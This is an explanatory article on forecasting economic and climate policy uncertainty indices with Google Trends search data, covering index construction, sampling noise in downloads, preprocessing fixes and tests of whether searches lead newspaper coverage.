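# Search-Engine Data as Predictors in Forecasts of Economic and Policy Uncertainty

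## Uncertainty indices and the terms of forecasting

An economic policy uncertainty (EPU) index measures how often newspapers write about uncertain economic policy. Economists use newspapers because they cannot observe uncertainty directly. If a firm puts off building a factory until it knows next year's tax rate, the national accounts do not record its doubt. Newspaper coverage, however, can be counted month by month over many decades. The first indices covered economic policy as a whole, and later ones covered narrower subjects such as climate policy. Forecasters now try to predict the indices themselves. They test whether outside information, such as the popularity of related Google searches or the state of credit and housing markets, improves on a forecast made from the index's own past.

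### From newspaper articles to an index

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched the digital archives of ten leading US newspapers from January 1985 onward. They counted only articles that contained "economic" or "economy"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and at least one policy term: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House". Close variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also qualified.

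Raw counts would rise whenever a newspaper printed more articles, so Baker and colleagues divide each count by the total number of articles in the same newspaper and month. They then divide each newspaper's series by its standard deviation over 1985 to 2009, which stops a newspaper with wide swings from dominating the result. Finally, they average the ten series month by month and rescale the average to a mean of 100 over the same period.

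In an invented example, an index uses two newspapers and a base period of four months. In month 1, 20 of the 5,000 articles in paper A match, or 4 per thousand. Over the base period, the standard deviation is 2 for paper A and 0.5 for paper B. The two standardised series average 3 over those months, so the last step multiplies everything by 100/3.

| Month | Paper A, matches per 1,000 | Paper B, matches per 1,000 | A ÷ 2 | B ÷ 0.5 | Average | Index |
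|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 2 (base) | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 (base) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 (base) | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 133.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 200 |

A reading of 200 means that, after standardisation, matching articles were about twice as common as in the base period. It is not a probability, and it does not mean that businesses felt twice as uncertain.

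Baker and colleagues used an audit to test whether a word count captures uncertainty. Trained students read 12,000 randomly selected articles and judged, using a 65-page manual, whether each one discussed economic policy uncertainty. The resulting index correlates closely with the computer's, at 0.86 in quarterly data from 1985 to 2012, but about a quarter of the variance is unshared. Some of that is presumably noise that no predictor can anticipate. The gap between the two indices is uncorrelated with GDP growth, so the computer's errors do not simply follow the business cycle.

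Heavy political coverage alone does not raise the index. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the partial federal shutdowns of November 1995 to January 1996, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike. It does spike around the Gulf Wars, the 9/11 attacks, the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy and the debt ceiling dispute of 2011. The same method yields separate indices for eleven policy categories and subcategories when articles must also contain additional terms, such as "health care" or "interest rate".

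### Climate policy uncertainty

A climate policy uncertainty (CPU) index applies the same approach to articles about climate policy. Besher, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) use three CPU indices in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, which they present as the first attempt to forecast such an index. Their main US index draws on eight newspapers, and all but the Tampa Bay Times are among the ten used for the EPU index. Their data for this index are monthly and run from April 1987 to June 2023, giving 435 observations.

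The global CPU index starts only in January 2000. It averages separate uncertainty measures for twelve countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Korea, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country is weighted by its GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels. If one country with three quarters of the combined GDP stood at 160 and another with the remaining quarter at 80, the weighted index would be 140, compared with a simple average of 120. A climate dispute in the United States or China can therefore move the global index much more than one in Australia. The third index is an alternative US series with different sources and aggregation. Its mean is about 1.5, so its level is not comparable with that of the main US index.

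Other CPU measures exist, so the name alone does not identify the series. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, built a new US index from newspaper coverage. It spikes around presidential announcements on international agreements, congressional debates and regulatory disputes. The OECD has its own indicator for twelve member countries from 1990 to 2018. These cannot be the twelve countries mentioned earlier, which include Brazil, China, India and South Africa, because those four are not OECD members. A forecasting result for one of these indices may not hold for another.

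### The US index in 2025 and 2026

The same problem affects the EPU index itself. FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries two monthly US series by Baker, Bloom and Davis. The news-only *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* corresponds most closely to the 2016 article. The broader *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* adds other components. In early conference slides, also titled *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, the three economists gave half the weight to news and one sixth each to expiring federal tax provisions, forecasters' disagreement about government purchases and their disagreement about inflation. The two series moved in the same direction in late 2025 but at very different levels.

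| Month | News-only index | Broader index |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 319.8 | 224.2 |
| October 2025 | 308.3 | 217.5 |
| November 2025 | 311.6 | 218.8 |
| December 2025 | 289.9 | 205.3 |
| January 2026 | 386.6 | 265.5 |

The broader index rose from 95.3 in October 2024 to 228.6 by February 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. Tariff announcements followed in April. Londono, Ma and Zer (2025), in *The Fourth SNB-FRB-BIS High-Level Conference on Global Risk, Uncertainty, and Volatility*, describe US and global EPU that month as unprecedented and attribute the rise mostly to trade policy. Londono, Ma and Wilson (2025), in *Costs of Rising Uncertainty*, put the mid-April peak of the US index at 8.3 standard deviations above its historical mean. A separate newspaper index of trade policy uncertainty was more than 16 standard deviations above its mean.

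Uncertainty then eased, though unevenly. Weekly averages of the daily US index fell from 428.4 in mid-July 2025 to 266.8 in mid-August, and the broader monthly index drifted down to about 205 by December. It jumped again in January 2026. Econbrowser's *Uncertainty Drivers* (2026), a blog post from that month, attributes a spike in the daily index mainly to the risk of a government shutdown. The shutdowns of the 1990s had little effect on the index, so similar events need not produce similar readings. The broader index stayed near 267 in February and March and dropped to 212.3 in April.

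Trade policy remained the outlier. Baker and colleagues report that the trade category of the index fell from 1,631.6 in May 2026 to 1,214.2 by August, then rose to 1,400.8 in September. In late November, *Why Has Global Trade Remained Resilient Despite High Trade Policy Uncertainty?* (Qin, 2026) still took high trade policy uncertainty as its starting point.

The most recent values of these series change after publication. On 31 March 2026 Baker and colleagues had January at 253.7, and by early May they had revised it to 265.5, nearly 5% higher. Forecasters call a series as it stood on a given date a vintage, and the vintage used to score a forecast can affect how accurate it looks. The daily index is also very volatile. It went from 449.5 on 3 April 2025 to 959.9 two days later, and Baker and colleagues show it rising from 194.8 to 709.6 and falling back to 263.5 within five days in September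 2026. Both peaks fell on a weekend, possibly because the share is less stable when there are fewer articles. Monthly averages remove much of this noise.

### Who uses the index, and who might use a forecast

Commercial data providers such as Bloomberg and Reuters carry the EPU index because banks, hedge funds, companies and policymakers ask for it, as Baker and colleagues note. Central banks follow it as an early sign of weaker spending. In the research that Londono, Ma and Wilson survey, a rise of one standard deviation in EPU precedes a fall in industrial production of just under 0.5%, with the trough about seven months later. A forecast of the index would give earlier warning. For climate policy, the users Besher and colleagues have in mind are governments deciding when to introduce a measure and investors weighing low-carbon projects. Gavriilidis and colleagues find that higher CPU lowers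 output and emissions while raising consumer prices, which leaves central banks with a difficult trade-off between supporting output and containing prices. However, the documented demand is mostly for the index itself, and demand for forecasts of it is more a reasonable expectation than an established practice.

### What makes these series hard to forecast

Besher and colleagues report the statistical properties of the main US CPU index for April 1987 to June 2021, the period on which they trained their models. The mean is 94.9 and the median 84.2. Half of all months lie between 63.6 and 108.0, but the maximum is 346.6, more than five standard deviations above the mean. The distribution is skewed to the right, with most months moderately low and a few very high. Its skewness is 1.86, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution. The global index is less extreme, with a maximum of 215.1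 and a skewness of 0.85, perhaps because calm in other countries dilutes a spike in one.

Spikes in uncertainty indices are the main difficulty for forecasters. They often follow events that can't be predicted from monthly data, such as an attack or a surprise announcement. They also dominate any average of past errors, so a method can rank first in a comparison because of luck in two or three months. Because large surprises are mostly upward, an error band of equal width above and below the forecast will understate the upside risk.

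Between spikes, the series are persistent, so high months tend to follow high months. An index's recent values are therefore strong predictors of its next value, and an outside series improves the forecast only if it adds information that those values don't already contain.

The persistence also fades slowly, a property known as long memory. The Hurst exponent summarises this property. It is 0.5 for a series with no long memory and between 0.5 and 1 for one whose correlations with the past die out gradually. The main US CPU index has an exponent of 0.78. In a stationary series with that exponent, the correlation between months k apart shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(2 × 0.78 − 2), or k^(−0.44), so at 16 months it is still about 30% of its one-month value. In a simple model where each month keeps 60% of the previous month's deviation from average, it would be less than a thousandth of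 its one-month value.

An upward trend or a lasting shift in level can produce a high Hurst exponent even without long memory. Besher and colleagues find that all three CPU indices trend clearly upward and fail the standard test for a stable mean. The EPU indices may have a similar problem, since the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog observed that in many countries they stayed well above their pre-recession levels after 2011. A model that uses many past months suits true long memory, while one that quickly discounts older months suits a shift in level. Forecasters cannot tell from the exponent alone which applies.

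### The vocabulary of a forecast

The target is the series that a forecaster wants to predict. A covariate is any other series that helps to forecast it, such as a search index, which is Google Trends' measure of a term's relative popularity on a scale of 0 to 100. Forecasters often call covariates exogenous, meaning only that they come from outside the equation. The target can still influence them, since alarming policy news may well send people to Google. Economists who study cause and effect use the word more strictly. Gavriilidis and colleagues look for "plausibly exogenous" shifts in uncertainty, meaning shifts that the state of the economy did not cause.

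Suppose an uncertainty index is 90, 110, 100 and 100 in its first four months, and 100, 120, 240 and 120 in the next four. A forecaster fits a model on the first four months and holds back the last four as the test window, the observations used to measure forecast error. The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead. With h = 1, the forecast for month 7 uses information up to month 6, and with h = 3, only up to month 4. A nowcast for month 7 is an estimate made before the official figure for that month comes out, often during the month itself. Nowcasting the EPU index has limited benefit because its makers publish a first monthly figure at about the end of the month and daily values the next day.

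A no-covariate benchmark forecasts the target using only the target's past values. The simplest version repeats the last known value. The table compares this benchmark, at h = 1, with a made-up forecast that also uses a search index.

| Month | Actual | Benchmark | Miss | With covariate | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 160 | 60 |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 60 |
| 7 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 200 | 40 |
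| 8 | 120 | 240 | 120 | 180 | 60 |

Two common measures turn these misses into a single number. For actual values y, forecasts f and n months in the test window, they are:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (y − f)² ]

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |y − f| / |y|

The root mean squared error, or RMSE, squares each miss before averaging, so large misses weigh heavily. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, expresses each miss as a percentage of the actual value.

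The covariate forecast has a lower RMSE than the benchmark (55.7 against 85.4) but a higher MAPE (44.2% against 41.7%). Nearly all of the benchmark's squared error comes from the single spike, which it failed to predict in month 7 and then wrongly projected into month 8. The covariate forecast predicted most of the spike but was far too high in the ordinary months, where MAPE gives errors more weight because the same miss is a larger percentage of a smaller number. MAPE also favors low forecasts in general. When an index is always positive, a forecast between zero and the actual value can be at most 100% wrong, while the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit.

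## How search counts become a monthly predictor

Forecasters usually take search data from Google Trends, a free service that Google launched in May 2006 with data going back to 2004 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google Trends*). The service's search index is not a count of searches.

### From searches to an index

The calculation starts with a sample, because the full record of billions of daily searches would take too long to process. Google sets out the rules on its help pages. It drops repeated searches by the same person within a short period, queries with apostrophes or other special characters, and the internal searches of its own products, including the AI features in its search engine. It then divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period. The period with the largest share gets 100, and the others follow in proportion:

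index = 100 × (share in this period) / (largest share in the download)

Google reports the result as a whole number. If too few people searched for the term, it reports 0. It also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and these are most noticeable for rarely searched terms.

In the invented example below, people search for a term 6,000 times a month for five months while total searches grow. In month 6, a news event raises the count to 30,000.

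| Month | Searches for the term | All searches (millions) | Term per million | Index, downloaded after month 5 | Index, downloaded after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 120 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 150 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | 30,000 | 150 | 200 | – | 100 |

Over the first five months the index falls by 60% although the number of searches never changes. In real data, the relative search intensity of most categories has likewise declined since 2004 as Google's user base has grown, so the OECD's *Weekly Tracker of GDP Growth*, which estimates economic activity from Google searches, has to correct for this.

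The last column shows a different problem, because the spike in month 6 becomes the new peak and halves every earlier value. The ratios between months stay the same, so a forecaster who downloads the whole series again and refits the model loses little accuracy. Keeping the old coefficients makes the forecast worse. If the model adds half a point to the forecast for each point of the search index, month 5 contributes 20 points with the earlier download and 10 with the later one, even though the searches are the same.

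Rounding matters most for small values, since a reported 1 can mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5. France and Shi (2017), in *Aggregating Google Trends*, calculated the effect on comparisons of two terms in one request. If both terms score 50, their true ratio is within about 2% of 1. If one scores 100 and the other 1, the more popular term could have 66 to 201 times as many searches. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, describes a worse case in which an unpopular term requested alongside popular ones can come back as zero in every period.

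A forecaster who only needs a term's movement over time can avoid this rounding problem by requesting each term separately. Comparing the popularity of many terms takes more work. West builds an "anchor bank", a set of queries at every level of popularity, and links them to one reference query through a chain of requests. He then searches the bank for an anchor about as popular as the new term, so that neither rounds to zero.

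### Term, place and period

Google Trends offers data for a search term, meaning the words as people type them, or for a topic, which also includes translations, misspellings and related expressions. Google recommends topics where they exist. A topic protects against changes in vocabulary. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons note that people looked up the pandemic as "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", so data for any one of those words could mislead if usage shifted. The drawback is that Google, not the forecaster, decides which searches belong to a topic. Hölzl and colleagues warn that the two kinds of data can lead to different conclusions, so it is worth running a forecast with both.

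A category filter deals with words that have several meanings. "Tariff", for example, can refer to a customs duty or to the price of electricity, and only the first has much to do with trade policy. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Trends Explore Page Adds Filter By Category*, reports that Google added these filters to its redesigned page in September 2026. Without a search term, they give data for the whole category. According to Google, the page also has a panel in which its Gemini models suggest up to eight search terms for a subject. These suggestions are convenient for forecasting next month, but in a test on past data they risk look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the time, because a recently built model may suggest words that became important only later.

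The searches should come from the place the target covers. US searches are the natural match for a US uncertainty index, but worldwide searches match the GDP-weighted global CPU index less well. A worldwide search index effectively weights countries by how much their residents use Google, and China, which has one of the largest GDP weights, blocks Google. Subnational data also have a drawback, since smaller places produce more zeros.

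According to *Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Log-Returns* (2022), Google supplies daily search data for periods under nine months, weekly data for nine months to five years, and monthly data for anything longer. A request that starts in 2004 therefore returns monthly values, which suits a monthly index. Weekly values are useful for a nowcast in the middle of a month, but the forecaster must decide how to divide a week that spans two months.

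Search data start in January 2004, whatever settings are used. The main US CPU index that Besher and colleagues use covers 435 months, 201 of them before that date. The EPU index's spikes around both Gulf Wars and the 9/11 attacks also came earlier. A model with a search covariate therefore has fewer uncertainty spikes to learn from, unless it treats the earlier years separately.

### Why two downloads of the same series differ

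Google regularly draws a new sample of searches, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. The size of this sampling error depends mainly on how many matching searches the sample contains. If that number is m, its typical random error is about √m, or 1/√m as a proportion. The error is about 1% with 10,000 matching searches, 10% with 100, and 50% with 4. An error in the peak month also affects all the other months, because Google divides their values by the peak month's value.

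Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, measured the effect of sampling on the series for "GDP Growth" from January 2009 to January 2019. They downloaded the series three times for Brazil and three times for the United States. If sampling made no difference, each pair of downloads would have a correlation of 1. The correlations were 0.50, 0.55 and 0.56 for Brazil, and 0.52, 0.58 and 0.66 for the United States. One of the Brazilian downloads peaked on a different date from the other two.

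Their remedy is to download the series many times and average the results. Two averages of seven downloads each, with no download in common, had a correlation of 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States. This is roughly what statistical theory predicts. If each download equals the true series plus independent noise, and r is the correlation between two downloads, then the correlation between two averages of n downloads is:

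n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With n = 7, the formula gives 0.89 for Brazil, where the mean correlation is 0.54, and 0.91 for the United States, where it is 0.58. The measured values are slightly better.

In a regression with one predictor, independent noise also shrinks the estimated coefficient toward zero, to about r times its true value. A forecaster who uses a single Brazilian download would on average estimate a coefficient a little over half its true size, and might discard a useful search term. The forecaster could also keep a meaningless term that fits the target by chance in one download but not in the next.

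Downloads for rarely searched terms agree much less closely. Medeiros and Pires also reconstructed the vintages of successive months by requesting US data on "Refined Petroleum" for three ten-year windows starting in January, February and March 2004. The windows overlap almost entirely, yet the correlations between the series ranged from 0.01 to 0.27. For windows starting in 2009, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. The correlations for "US inflation", a more popular term, were 0.44 to 0.64 in the older windows and as high as 0.85 in the newer ones. By the formula above, if single downloads for a term correlate at 0.27, each average must include about 25 downloads for two averages to correlate at 0.9.

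Medeiros and Pires then used a simulation to test whether averaging downloads helps a forecaster pick the right covariates. They collected 14 downloads for each country, covering 20 economic search terms over 120 months. In each of 1,000 rounds, they chose five terms at random and built an artificial target from them, adding noise with the same variance as the signal. They then ran all 20 terms through LASSO, a regression that drops weak covariates by setting their coefficients to zero. In the single-download version, they built the target from one download and ran LASSO on each of the other 13 in turn. In the averaged version, they built the target from the mean of seven downloads and ran LASSO on the mean of the other seven.

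| Coefficients of the five true terms | US, single download | US, average of seven | Brazil, single download | Brazil, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from −10 to 10 | 51.1% | 64.7% | 56.2% | 67.6% |
| 1 or 2 | 62.7% | 73.8% | 68.1% | 76.1% |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | 58.3% | 66.8% | 61.1% | 68.8% |

The figures are the mean percentage of correctly selected terms, which averaging raised in every case, by 8 to 14 percentage points. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of averaging somewhat, because the two versions have different targets. In the single-download version, the target contains the random noise of one download, which no other download could reproduce. Real unemployment or policy uncertainty does not depend on Google's sampling. Medeiros and Pires also do not separately report how many irrelevant terms LASSO selected.

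Medeiros and Pires ran their test on real data from Brazil's COVID-19 epidemic in 2020. Official counts of severe acute respiratory syndrome, which was closely tied to COVID-19 that year, arrived about two weeks late, so a nowcast was useful. They fitted LASSO to data from February to May, using only search terms such as "COVID symptoms" as predictors, then predicted daily cases and deaths from June onward. They did this with each of eight separate downloads of the search data and with the average of all eight.

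| RMSE | Average of eight downloads | Best single download | Mean of the single downloads | Worst single download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 888.6 | 900.6 | 1,058.1 | 1,341.0 |
| New deaths | 149.2 | 144.4 | 159.3 | 175.3 |

For cases, averaging the downloads gave a lower error than any individual download, and the worst download's error was 51% higher than the average's. For deaths, the best individual download did better than the average, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which download would be best, so averaging is still the sensible choice. None of the models included past cases, so the results don't show whether searches improve on a forecast from past cases.

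Few researchers take this precaution. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies published up to 2021 and found that the large majority did not consider whether their data were reliable across samples. Many published results may therefore depend partly on the day the researchers downloaded their data.

### Repairing a noisy series

Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, point out that Google stores each result for 24 hours and returns identical numbers until midnight UTC. Collecting seven different downloads to average therefore takes about a week. This is manageable for a monthly forecast but too slow for one needed the same day, so Djorno and colleagues developed corrections that work on a single download.

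Djorno and colleagues identify four defects in Google's search data: zeros that hide low but real search activity, sampling noise, long-term trends, and breaks when Google changes its methods. Google announced improvements to its data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022, but it makes other changes without notice. When the researchers repeatedly downloaded data for the same 161 flu-related terms in 52 US locations, zeros made up 64% of the values on 11 February 2024, 84% two weeks later and 87% by late April.

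The first step is to reduce the number of zeros in the search data. Djorno and colleagues began with 28,580 series, one for each combination of term and location. They kept the 814 with at most 30% zeros and discarded near-duplicates and those with more than 99% zeros. They clustered the remaining 8,841 by correlation into 341 groups whose members rise and fall together. They then requested data from Google for each group as a single query, joining the terms with a plus sign, which Google treats as "or".

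Requesting several search terms together leaves fewer zeros in the data because Google applies its privacy threshold to the group's total. In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros when downloaded separately. The combined request had 40% zeros, while adding up the three separate series left 60%, because Google had already removed the suppressed searches from each one.

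The next repair smooths out noise. For a series x, Djorno and colleagues fit a smooth curve f that minimises:

Σ (x − f)² + λ × ∫ (f″)² dt

The first part penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises bends in the curve. A larger λ gives a smoother curve but flattens real peaks. The chosen λ was the value that best predicted the next raw observation in the training data. Smoothing was applied to the 622 noisiest of the 1,155 series.

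Smoothing the whole series at once introduces look-ahead, because the smoothed value for March then depends partly on April and May. A test on past data will look better than any real forecast could. Djorno and colleagues avoid this by fitting the curve only to a window of past observations and keeping the curve's last point, then moving the window forward a week and repeating.

Finally, they remove trends. They use a statistical test to sort the series into those that vary around a constant level, follow a straight or curved trend, or wander without a fixed path. They subtract the fitted trend from series that have one and replace wandering series with their week-to-week changes. They estimate the trends on the training data alone, again to prevent look-ahead.

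Djorno and colleagues tested the repaired data only on one-week-ahead forecasts of US flu hospitalizations, nationally and for each state and Washington, DC. The test covered 80 weeks from October 2022 to April 2024. The benchmark, which had no covariates, predicted each week's change from the previous change and the previous forecast error. The table gives the mean squared error of each model with search data divided by that of the benchmark, so values below 1 are improvements.

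| Search data in the model | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Forecasts were less accurate with raw search data than with no search data. The fully repaired data cut the mean squared error by 58% nationally and 24% across the states, and forecasts improved for 88% of the states. The equivalent reductions in RMSE, the square root of that measure, are about 35% and 13%.

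The evidence is stronger for the states, where a test on 4,080 forecasts makes chance an unlikely explanation. The national result is based on 80 forecasts. One test showed no significant difference in mean errors (p = 0.37), while the result of the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard comparison of two forecasts' accuracy, was just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044). A few unusual weeks could account for much of the national gain.

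Most of the improvement came from grouping, which removed zeros and also reduced the number of candidate covariates. Djorno and colleagues selected covariates by their correlation with hospitalizations, taking the top 2% of raw terms and the top quarter of repaired series. This gave an average of roughly 11 covariates from about 550 raw terms per location, compared with 6 from about 22 repaired series. The raw model had more coefficients to estimate from its 104 weeks of data and many more candidate terms that could match hospitalizations by luck. Part of its failure may be due to overfitting rather than poor data.

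Flu is also an easy case for choosing search terms, because its symptoms and seasons are well known. Djorno and colleagues expect the choice to be harder in other fields, and policy uncertainty is a clear example. But a forecaster with a monthly target and national data on popular terms will find far fewer zeros than Djorno and colleagues found in weekly state-level data.

### Joining downloads and removing drift

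A forecaster with a monthly target can get the whole series since 2004 in one request. Someone who wants several years of daily data, for instance to nowcast the daily EPU index, has to join many short downloads, each scaled to its own peak of 100.

Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, joined blocks of search data from September 2019 to December 2024 into one series. They requested blocks of 250 days, each sharing 45 days with the one before. For every shared day, they divided the earlier block's value by the new block's value. They discarded the most extreme ratios and took the median on a logarithmic scale. They multiplied the new block by the resulting factor and averaged the two values for each shared day before adding the next block. They then rescaled the full series to a peak of 100.

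Suppose the values on three shared days are 20, 25 and 30 in the old block and 40, 50 and 66 in the new one. The old-to-new ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. Their median, 0.5, is the scaling factor, so a later day at 90 in the new block becomes 45. Using the median keeps one odd day from distorting the result. Errors still accumulate because each factor affects all later blocks. A series of this length needs about ten blocks and nine joins. If each factor is typically off by 3% in a random direction, the last block will typically be off by about 9% relative to the first, which can look like a real change in interest.

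A monthly series prevents this by fixing the long-run level. *Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Log-Returns* does this simply, downloading daily data one month at a time and multiplying each month's data by that month's value in a long monthly series. However, this method can give different averages to months with the same total interest. For example, two months may both stand at 60 in the monthly series. If searches in one are equal every day, each day reads 100 and becomes 60. If the other has one day at 100 and 29 at 10, these become 60 and 6, and the month's average is only about 8.

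Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2021), in *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends*, offer a more careful solution. They show that daily data miss long-run trends, and their procedure corrects this while reducing sampling noise. Their software function, *ts_gtrends_mwd*, uses the Chow-Lin method to combine daily, weekly and monthly downloads. This regression technique fills in values for short periods while keeping them consistent with the longer ones. Bleher and Dimpfl (2022), in *Knitting Multi-Annual High-Frequency Google Trends to Predict Inflation and Consumption*, propose another regression-based method, which works with data as frequent as every minute.

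Joining leaves the drift from growing total searches untouched. Logarithms show how to remove it:

log(share) = log(searches for the term) − log(all searches)

The last part is the same for every term in a given country and month. A forecaster can therefore average the log shares of many terms and subtract that average from each one, which cancels the growth in total searches. The terms must cover a wide range of subjects. If they all concern economic policy, a general rise in policy worries will raise the average, and subtracting the average will remove the signal the forecaster wants.

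The OECD corrects for drift in its tracker, which draws on 215 categories and topics. *Tracking activity in real time with Google Trends* (Woloszko, 2020) describes the original version for 46 countries and how it adjusts for a long-term bias common to the search series. The OECD also converts each series to growth over the same period a year earlier. This removes regular seasonal patterns and turns a steady decline into a constant that a regression can absorb. However, it loses the first year of data and spreads any break in Google's methods over twelve months. Google changed its methods in January 2022, for example, so every growth rate for that year compares new data with old.

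### The official Trends API

Google has addressed the scaling problem with an API, an interface through which software can request data directly. Google (2025) announced it on 24 July 2025 as an alpha, or early test version. It offers daily, weekly, monthly and yearly data for countries and their regions, up to two days before the request. The values still measure relative interest, not the number of searches, but the API does not reset the peak to 100 with each request. A forecaster can therefore add the latest month to a stored series without downloading everything again, and coefficients fitted last year still apply because the scale is the same. Google did not promise to remove sampling noise, so repeated downloads are still a sensible check.

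Access to the Google Trends API is still limited. In August 2025 Google said it would admit the first testers from mid-September and "start very small", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. In September 2026 Rijo cited a report from the data company Scrapfly that the API was still in alpha in August 2026, with no published price or general release date. Google still invites applications and gives priority to developers who have a specific use in mind and will provide feedback. Everyone else relies on the Google Trends website or unofficial tools. The maintainers of pytrends, a widely used unofficial tool, archived it in April 2025.

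The main limitation for forecasting monthly uncertainty indices is the short history. The API covers a rolling window of 1,800 days, which Google rounds to five years. That gives 59 or 60 months of data, compared with more than 270 since January 2004. If a forecaster converts the data to year-over-year growth and holds back another twelve months for testing, at most 36 observations remain to fit the model. In early December 2026 the window reached back to around the start of 2022, so it avoided the break of January 2022 but excluded the financial crisis, the debt ceiling dispute of 2011 and the start of the pandemic. Users can build a longer series by saving months before they drop out of the window, but they would not have ten years of data until the early 2030s.

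## Why searches and economic conditions might predict policy uncertainty

A covariate can improve a forecast of an uncertainty index only if it moves before newspaper coverage does. Economists have proposed plausible reasons why internet searches and economic conditions might both do this, but they have tested those reasons less often than they have proposed them. The strongest results so far come from stock markets and foreign uncertainty indices rather than from searches.

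### The case for search data

*EURQ* (Bontempi, Frigeri and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest argument for using searches. Some uncertainty is irreducible, like the roll of a die, but much of it comes from missing knowledge. People who don't know whether a tax credit will survive the next budget can try to find out, and many use a search engine. *EURQ* cites an estimate that 58% to 66% of web queries are for information, while the rest are for a particular website or a purchase. When many people start to worry about the same policy, searches for it should rise. Searches made for private reasons, such as a student looking up the European Central Bank for an essay, add only noise because they don't peak at the same time.

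Search data also arrive within days, while official statistics take weeks. This speed helps much more in estimating GDP than in forecasting the EPU index, which is itself available almost at once. To improve a forecast of the index, searches have to contain information about next month's newspaper coverage.

Searches might predict policy uncertainty if people worry about things that journalists have not yet covered. A worker who hears rumours of layoffs may look up unemployment benefits before any newspaper writes about benefit rules. Bontempi and colleagues built a US index from searches, called the economic uncertainty-related queries (EURQ) index. It reached 235.8 in February 2005, during the debate over Social Security reform, while the EPU index was below its average. They take this as evidence that searches capture concerns that newspapers miss. For a forecaster of the EPU index, however,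 the high EURQ reading would have been a false alarm.

The pandemic gives more support to the idea that searches might predict policy uncertainty. The EURQ index peaked in March 2020 and the EPU index in May. Bontempi and colleagues suggest that people stop searching once they have learned what they need, whereas journalists keep covering the subject. A burst of searches might therefore precede several months of heavy coverage. But this is a single episode, and both indices had already jumped by March.

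### Whether news comes first

Searches may not help forecast policy uncertainty if news causes them. For example, a government announces a tariff, newspapers report it, and readers type "tariff" into Google. Search volume and newspaper coverage then rise in the same month and correlate well, but the searches give no advance warning. If readers react a few weeks late, the search index only repeats information the forecaster already has from newspaper coverage.

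Bontempi and colleagues tested which comes first in eight categories of US policy. For each category they compared a monthly count of newspaper articles containing certain terms with the volume of Google searches for the same terms. The first equation predicts the news:

news(t) = a + Σ bᵢ × news(t − i) + Σ cᵢ × searches(t − i) + error(t)

The sums run over the previous p months. If every c is zero, past searches add nothing to what past news predicts. If the data reject this hypothesis, economists say that searches "Granger-cause" news, meaning that past searches help predict news, whether or not they cause it. A second equation swaps the two series and tests whether past news predicts searches. The correlation between the errors of the two equations measures how closely surprises in news and searches coincide within a month.

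| Result | Strong same-month link | Weak same-month link |
|---|---|---|
| Searches lead news | Fiscal policy; sovereign debt and currency crises | Health care |
| News leads searches | Monetary policy; trade policy | Regulation |
| Neither leads | Entitlement programs | National security |

Searches are promising predictors of a newspaper index only in the categories where they lead it. The terms behind those results include "debt ceiling", "sovereign debt" and "Affordable Care Act", the name of the 2010 US health insurance law. Bontempi and colleagues conclude that people follow taxes, health care and debt crises without prompting, but look up interest rates, trade rules and financial regulation only after the press reports a change. This makes searches less promising for anticipating the uncertainty of 2025 and 2026, much of which came from trade policy.

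Some of these classifications are fragile. *Uncertainty, Perception and the Internet* (Bontempi, Frigeri and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, used 132 months of data, from 2004 to 2014. The direction of each lead was the same, but the same-month correlation was 0.31 for regulation and only about 0.10 for trade policy. In the 2021 version the reverse is true, with the stronger link for trade policy. Testing eight categories in two directions also means sixteen tests, and at the 5% level chance alone would produce nearly one false lead on average. The tests also measure fit to past data rather than the accuracy of forecasts for months outside the sample.

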